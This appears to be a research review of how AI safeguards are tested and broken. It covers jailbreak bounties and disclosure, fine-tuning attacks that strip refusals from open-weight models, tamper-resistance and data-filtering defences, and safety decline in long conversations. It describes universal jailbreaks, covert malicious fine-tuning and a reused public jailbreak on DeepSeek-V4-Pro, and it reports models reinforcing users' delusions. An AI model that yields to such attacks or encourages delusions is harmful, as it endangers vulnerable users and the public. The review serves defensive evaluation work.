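A small team of experts may share the same habits and miss the same attacks. Bounties bring in more people by paying outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the company must accept the researcher, who then signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and submits findings for grading against a rubric that participants can't see.

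When a bounty ends without a winner, the total time spent gives a lower bound on the effort needed. Assuming again that the chance of success is constant, 300 hours without a jailbreak implies an average search time of at least 100 hours, at 95% confidence. But the chance may be far from constant. If a jailbreak takes 20 hours of continuous work, 300 people who each try for an hour will never find it, while ten people who each spend 30 hours might. A bounty's total hours are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were divided and how skilled the participants were.

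Anthropic's 2025 tests show the risk of relying on total hours of testing. Invited attackers spent thousands of hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but participants in the later public challenge found one within a week.

The terms of a bounty also affect who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that comments on the website Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 were largely critical, partly because of its NDA. One commenter with an interest in the field wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many capable people stayed away, but the bounty's results don't include the work of anyone who did. Narrow rules exclude other people, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to programmes that open for only a month or two and cover only particular products or types of attack.

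Contests can test many models at once, which makes them more useful for comparisons. AISI and Gray Swan ran a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge, in which people attacked models in a range of situations. AISI then compared the average success of selected attacks against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a science test. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097).

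This result counts against the hope that smarter models would learn to recognise and resist manipulation without extra safeguards. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but Davies considers the effect small compared with what companies achieve through dedicated work. He acknowledges that GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability. Imperfect measures tend to make relationships look weaker than they are. AISI adds that greater capability can help an attacker, for example if the model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

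### Two findings about GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's automated search in July 2026 found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in an essay on August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so he presumably considers the two findings compatible. The essay doesn't describe the jailbreak, but OpenAI's system card describes similar ones that AISI found. AISI's tests differed from FAR.AI's in several ways.

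Both tests covered cybersecurity, but they used different kinds of requests, which might explain the difference. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report explains that, for the technical half of its test, FAR.AI chose requests that would be hard to pass off as legitimate. AISI's jailbreaks worked for tasks such as finding software flaws, which security staff do every day. Safeguards have to allow much of that work, so attackers can more easily disguise harmful requests as legitimate ones. FAR.AI also tested only chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, while AISI tested long tasks in which the model used tools.

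Timing may explain part of the difference. The AISI testing that OpenAI describes took place before the July 9 launch, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of July 13, so it faced safeguards that OpenAI had already repaired. But AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of the same kind, so the repairs probably didn't solve the underlying problem.

Different definitions of success probably matter less. FAR.AI's 75% threshold amounts to about 85% of cybersecurity requests after correcting for successes its grader misses. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every request it was tried on, so it would have easily met that threshold. OpenAI gives no such rate for the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. The reasoning setting doesn't explain the result either, because FAR.AI first screened Sol at medium reasoning effort, which it says generally makes a model easier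 to break than high effort does.

The difference in method most likely explains the difference in results. FAR.AI used fixed attacks that it had not tailored to Sol, whereas AISI's experts could adjust each attack after seeing the classifiers' verdicts and the monitor's reasoning. The results are therefore compatible, since Sol resisted a large collection of ready-made attacks but not experts with this inside information.

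No published test separates the experts' skill from their special access. If similar experts attacked Sol with an ordinary account and still succeeded within hours, the leaderboard result would be much less reassuring. If they needed weeks, AISI's times would mostly be due to the special access.

FAR.AI's estimate that a jailbreak for Sol costs more than $14,200 also applies only to its own method, and an attacker would choose whichever method was cheapest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the six hours AISI's experts spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,800.

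### What happens to a jailbreak after someone finds it

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the public record leaves out many results like these. They blame missing reporting channels, restrictive NDAs and companies grading the findings themselves. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from the changes they propose, but their work also means they have tried to use the existing system.

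According to the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that it produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

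Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button with no acknowledgement and a legal form with no promise of action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works. They also dispute Google's premise, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

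AISI's experience gives each side some support. OpenAI fixed particular jailbreaks quickly, but AISI expected to find more of the same kind, so a permanent solution may well take the long effort that Google describes. That difficulty is still a weak reason not to accept reports, because a developer can fix known jailbreaks while it works on the general problem, and the reports would provide examples for that work.

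Researchers admitted to a bounty programme face strict limits on what they can disclose. Anthropic's programme forbids them to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

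Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A published jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes it, and the details may be useful for longer. OpenAI kept parts of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards confidential because they could help attackers, and withheld some biological attack scenarios for a similar reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but they object that the NDAs also cover general findings and never expire. In cybersecurity, by contrast, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months and then published it.

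Anthropic's practice suggests that strict secrecy isn't always necessary. Its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone, without an NDA. Participants may share their findings with other affected companies, and publish them once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company set this up after the US government intervened over the model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains why its biology programme is so much stricter. Another possible reason is that defenders can patch software once they know of a flaw, whereas a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous after it gets out. That would justify keeping the recipe secret, but not concealing the fact that somebody obtained it.

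The companies also decide how serious each jailbreak is, often using rubrics they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to rate findings as minor, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. In the experience of Gleave's organisation, which tests models for several developers, the developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetable for fixes. Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from answering reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk might later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

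The essay argues convincingly that companies could hide results, but it can't show how many they have hidden, because NDAs make this hard to find out and the authors' own experiences are only a few cases. Companies do publish some unfavourable results. OpenAI disclosed that AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round, and Anthropic reported the universal jailbreak from its public challenge. Still, a company's statement that its bounty found nothing deserves less weight if the participants can't contradict it.

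### A clearing house and FLARE-AI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes immediately. NDAs should let researchers inform governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers should publish their rubrics, ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert, and accept reports all year. They should also regularly share jailbreak data with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement for this.

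The two authors propose an independent clearing house for the longer term. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearing house would grade it by a common standard with help from outside specialists, then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher could publish an account and collect a reward funded by the participating developers. The clearing house would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks were found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

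When companies run separate programmes, one may fix a jailbreak and allow the researcher to publish it while the same method still works on a competitor's model. Notifying all the companies at once, with a shared deadline, lets them respond before publication.

The model for this proposal is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It passes each report to the affected companies, helps coordinate the fixes and publishes an advisory afterwards. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published their own study of how far this approach could work for AI safeguards.

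In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. This lets researchers use an established institution instead of waiting for a new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage. A company that ignores emails about jailbreaks could also ignore these reports, but a third party would have a record of them.

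The comparison with software has limits because a programmer can often correct the faulty code and test that the bug is gone, while a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many close variations open. "Fixed" could therefore mean anything from blocking a single prompt to closing off a whole type of attack. Statistics on repair times would be misleading unless the clearing house tested variations before it accepted a fix. The clearing house would also be an attractive target for theft, since it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for weapons requests.

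Jailbreak counts would also need careful interpretation. A popular model with a generous bounty might receive more reports than a weaker model that few people had tried to break. The clearing house could reduce this problem by asking all researchers, including those who found nothing, how long they had searched.

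## Fine-tuning and open-weight experiments

The tests described so far leave the model unchanged. A jailbreak has to get past the safeguards on every request, and the developer can block it once it becomes known. An attacker who can train the model further may need to succeed only once, because the altered model then answers plainly worded harmful requests.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its abilities intact, so further training can weaken the refusals without teaching the model anything new about weapons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites work that describes safety training as a "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

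In 2023, Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) warned that fine-tuning such models even on ordinary, widely used data could weaken their refusals, though less than harmful data did.

Fine-tuning also weakens the safeguards of newer models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The researchers tried 40 training settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result that left the model useful. A company that adapts a model to its own documents would therefore usually do less damage, but it would have to retest the model to confirm this.

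### Fine-tuning services

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps its outer safeguards and can test the altered model before the customer can use it. Screening the training examples works well against attackers who don't hide what they are doing. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), a commercial service flagged 99% of an openly harmful dataset and rejected the job, but disguised data got through. *Trojan-Speak* (March 2026) reported that adversarial fine-tuning could get a model past Constitutional Classifiers without the usual loss of capability.

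A developer that discovers such an attack can still respond effectively because it holds the only copy of the altered model. It can delete the model, ban the customer, retrain its classifiers and limit fine-tuning to vetted customers. The developer loses these options once the weights are public.

### Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

With an open-weight model, only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and the developer can't recall a model that turns out to be unsafe. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that users had been downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable the safeguards, so someone who wants such a model may not need to train one.

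Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that a defence can at best make this onerous, so evaluators try to measure the effort required. They test the model on harmful tasks, then test it again at intervals as they retrain it. They report how much retraining the model needed to reach a chosen level of harmful capability, often that of a similar model without the safeguard. They usually measure retraining in tokens of training data, computing cost or steps, where a step is one update of the weights based on a small batch of examples.

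Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this measure formally. If *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the model's average error on the harmful task after *t* steps of an attack *A*, and *ε* is the error at which the attack counts as successful, the recovery time is

*τ*(*A*) = the smallest *t* for which *L*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *ε*

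The attacker can choose the method, so the model's real resistance is the smallest *τ*(*A*) among all available attacks. An attack that succeeds in 500 steps shows the resistance is at most 500, but one that fails after 10,000 steps sets no upper or lower limit, since a different attack might succeed in 50.

Fine-tuning, like some jailbreaks, can make a model less capable, so evaluators also have to check that it stays useful. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the answers that sounded most harmful, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore exclude attacks that lowered the score by more than a tenth.

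Test results can depend heavily on the size of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a small attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness score after this attack was 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with it. Under a full-strength attack, the score with the same defence rose to at least 0.82. A developer who reported only the small attack could therefore make the model seem highly resistant without stating anything false.

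### Defences that train a model to keep refusing

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, under nine kinds of attack. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping most of its general ability. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but larger models did no better in a smaller test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

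One of the five defences was TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to keep refusing after them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers tried. In the later tests, TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the defended model's MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the original model. Part of the drop came from the model ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR's small advantage may therefore be partly due to the model being less capable.

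Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands of harmful examples or more, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) also concludes that defences weaken as training continues. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and another defence also failed against simpler attacks that involved no retraining and succeeded 16% to 96% of the time.

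Newer defences may do better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which kept its lead over other methods as the number of fine-tuning steps grew. Its developers also tested it against several kinds of adaptive attack, but they chose those attacks themselves, and TAR's history is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

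### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all, instead of training them to refuse. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions.

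The filter began with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents about biological threats. In the strict version, the team discarded every document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the suspicious documents from the final phase, which reduced the share removed to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

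The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

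The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same documents that had supplied the list of terms, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a model internally processes harmful material.

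The 10,000-step attack was long compared with earlier tests, but it took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need, and one who succeeded could share the retrained model with everyone else.

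Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could still use information they hadn't learned in training. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts with the questions.

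How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is persuasive for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for a project that requires finding dozens of papers, judging which are reliable and combining them. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at searching for information about it, as human novices are, but they know of no test of this in large models.

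The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and weak for their time. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and tested factual recall rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work. The result is good evidence that filtering can remove a body of facts, but much weaker evidence about far more capable models, which might work out some of the missing facts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can combine harmless pieces of training data into dangerous abilities.

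### A challenge to the result

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights in an equivalent form, which left every answer the same but changed how quickly the models learned during an attack. They then fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 held-out questions.

| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions |
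|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model removed all of its disadvantage on the training questions and more than half on the new ones. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering once evaluators account for such changes.

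The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It used only three runs per condition and far fewer steps than the original attack, and it trained the models on quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had used scientific documents. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so some of the apparent recovery may have come from the models learning to guess better. The retest therefore doesn't show that the 10,000-step result would disappear, though it does show that slow recovery under one attack is weak evidence that knowledge is missing.

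Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model's lack of knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will learn slowly. For example, a model with a single weight *a* might answer *ax* to an input *x*, where *x* is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is *x* itself. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0, it always answers 0, which gives no information about the correct answer. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes the model always right.

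A real model would have to learn many separate facts about biology, so the example is weak evidence of how fast it would recover that knowledge. But it does show that a model's lack of knowledge is not enough to support a safety argument that the model would be slow to learn it.

### Other ways to leave knowledge out

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

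They also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject. Restoring medical performance took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger advantage for document filtering over other defences. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered one, which eases the concern that models can't learn to refuse questions about subjects they don't understand.

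*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
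|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of retraining needed by 20 compared with document filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. Encouragingly, the advantage grew with model size. But the retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, about as much text as a few hundred journal articles, or 0.01% of the model's original training data.

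The effect of document filtering lasted for only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning in this experiment, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted about 300 million. The models and subjects differed, but much of the gap is probably due to how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. In line with this, the models trained with suppression were still worse at medical questions than those with filtering alone, even well after the suppression models had caught up with the unfiltered models at predicting papers.

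Another approach confines unwanted knowledge to one part of the model and then removes that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated this way took as many steps to retrain as one trained on strictly filtered data. It still resisted retraining when compared with filtered models of equal general ability, so lower ability doesn't fully explain the result.

These methods suit some harms better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, so its success may depend on details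 that developers rarely publish.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer that can't rely on built-in safeguards can instead measure how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. They let it browse the web during the biology training, so the test also covered an attacker who looks up missing information.

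OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an altered version of gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models at the time, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both areas tested. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach that level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the altered one.

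This result is a stronger basis for releasing a model than a high refusal rate, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards remaining intact. OpenAI also had better training methods than most attackers would. But the result covers only the methods and tools of 2025, and the company can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a way to elicit more capability from it. The comparison with other open-weight models is less reassuring, since small increases in risk from a series of releases could add up to a large one.

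Few developers publish such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

The argument for releasing gpt-oss also holds only while open-weight models are too weak to be very dangerous. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. Once an altered open-weight model reaches the "High" level, its developer would have to show that the safeguards in its weights could withstand a determined attacker, and no published defence has yet withstood one.

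## Repeated tests as conversations lengthen and models age

A test result describes one system at one time, usually in short conversations. Safeguards may protect less well later. Developers and researchers often call this degradation, but they use the word for at least five different changes.

| Change | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer conversations | The same model behaves less safely after many messages | Several controlled experiments, mostly about mental health |
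| New versions | An update makes the model easier to break | Some repeated tests, with results in both directions |
| Spread of attacks | More people learn a jailbreak that already works | Individual cases, but little on how fast attacks spread |
| Different requests | Users ask for more of what the safeguards handle badly | Mostly assertion |
| New tools and uses | The system does work that the original tests left out | Developers' accounts of incidents |

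Only a new version changes the model itself. The other four can make a system less safe even if the developer leaves the model alone.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI gave no figures. Its statement was about people in distress rather than attackers who want help with weapons, and most later research has the same focus.

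Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same conversation history, in which a fictional user called Lee gradually comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation and an older OpenAI model encourages him. They sent 12 test messages, including one about stopping psychiatric medication, after 0, 50 or 116 turns of this history. Human raters scored each reply for risky behaviour from 0 to 3.

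GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro also got significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant improved, doing more to challenge Lee's beliefs or direct him to outside help as the history grew. A longer history can evidently help a model, because it contains more signs that the user is unwell. But the later turns were also more delusional, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and content. It also used a single conversation and, in nearly all cases, one reply per test message.

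*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers replayed excerpts of up to 20 messages and had the tested model write the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages before the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

One possible explanation is that models copy the bad replies already in the conversation. Moore and colleagues therefore controlled for how often the chatbot had shown the same behaviour earlier. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about as much. Conversation length had no clear effect on flattery or active help with harm. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time,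 so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Neutral padding better isolates the effect of length. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. With random text as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half, to about 40%, according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing nearly all the harmful tasks.

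Grok's lower refusal rate didn't make it more useful to an attacker, because it also lost the ability to complete tasks, and its score on harmless ones fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. All of these models are old, but the experiment is good evidence that length by itself has no consistent effect on refusals.

Persistent pressure has a much clearer effect. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim. Across three open-weight models and two harmful prompts, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the share was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

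In all six pairings of model and prompt, between two thirds and three quarters of the total decline occurred by the sixth reply, so a test with six exchanges would detect most of it. *ADVERSA* (2026), another test with an automated attacker, recorded four successful jailbreaks in 15 conversations, three of them in the first round. Both studies are small, and Salmani and Lewis relied on one automated grader without human checks.

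Studies of users in distress also disagree about timing. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users and found that risk typically built up over several turns. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when users expressed their distress only indirectly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through 30 simulated days and identified four patterns of change, which an average over all models could hide.

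### What developers changed for long conversations

The week after OpenAI's statement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) introduced a test made up of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

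Warning signs can also appear across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. Together with further training, the update improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others.

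Without a baseline, these percentages are hard to interpret. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also designed the tests itself, around the problem it was trying to fix. It says it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where they could help against people who split a forbidden project across several conversations.

### The same test on successive versions

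Some repeated tests show clear improvement. On a test of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.5 in 86%. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models with the same grader, and the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models.

Part of the decline in *JailMeter* may come from training against these published attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers may increasingly configure systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks.

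In other tests, safety has both improved and worsened from one model to the next. Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour in 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, about 50% of GPT-4o's and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Comparing only the first and last would miss the intermediate model, which many people used. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes Franco's finding that robustness rose from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and mostly fell back with Fable 5.1, although the attacker model had also changed by then. It concludes that operators shouldn't carry over a safety assessment from one version to the next, even for a minor update. That advice is sound even if the decline was smaller than it looked.

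A model can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs of a test on the same GPT-5 API endpoint, the address through which software reaches the model. In August 2025, bad behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed good ones such as suggesting help by about ten to one. In October, the good behaviours outweighed the bad by a similar margin. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 between the two runs, which probably explains the reversal. In the company's own test of difficult mental health conversations, 27% of the older version's responses met its standard, compared with 92% of the newer version's.

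Some tests can't detect whether safeguards have become stronger or weaker. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report notes that FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. The newer models' safeguards could be much stronger or somewhat weaker than the older ones', and the search would still have found none.

### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more people learn it, even if the model doesn't change. A new version of the model gives the developer a chance to block it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's test of whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so with its open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

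The model refused every harmful request that the researchers sent without a jailbreak. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official API, with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every area. One attack, a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on the new model every time without modification and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

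The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker would lose little by using one of these methods.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak and that the company had not fixed a publicly known flaw. It doesn't show whether the safeguards had become weaker, because FAR.AI gives no results for V3.2 on the same requests. The perfect score on plain requests also shows that a repeated test without attacks could be misleading, since DeepSeek might have reported 100% refusals for version after version while the same public jailbreak kept working.

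DeepSeek could still add a filter to its own API, though not to the copies people have downloaded. The test doesn't measure how many people use the jailbreak.

### Different requests and new uses

A safeguard can fail more often over time because the mix of requests changes. Suppose it fails on 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 20% of disguised ones. If disguised requests grow from 5% to 30% of all harmful requests, the overall failure rate rises from about 2% to 6.7%, even though neither the safeguard nor the disguises have changed.

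Little public evidence shows how large such shifts are. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but warns that this figure may change with its methods and users' behaviour. If the figure rose next year, outsiders could not tell whether more people were in danger or the detector had become more sensitive.

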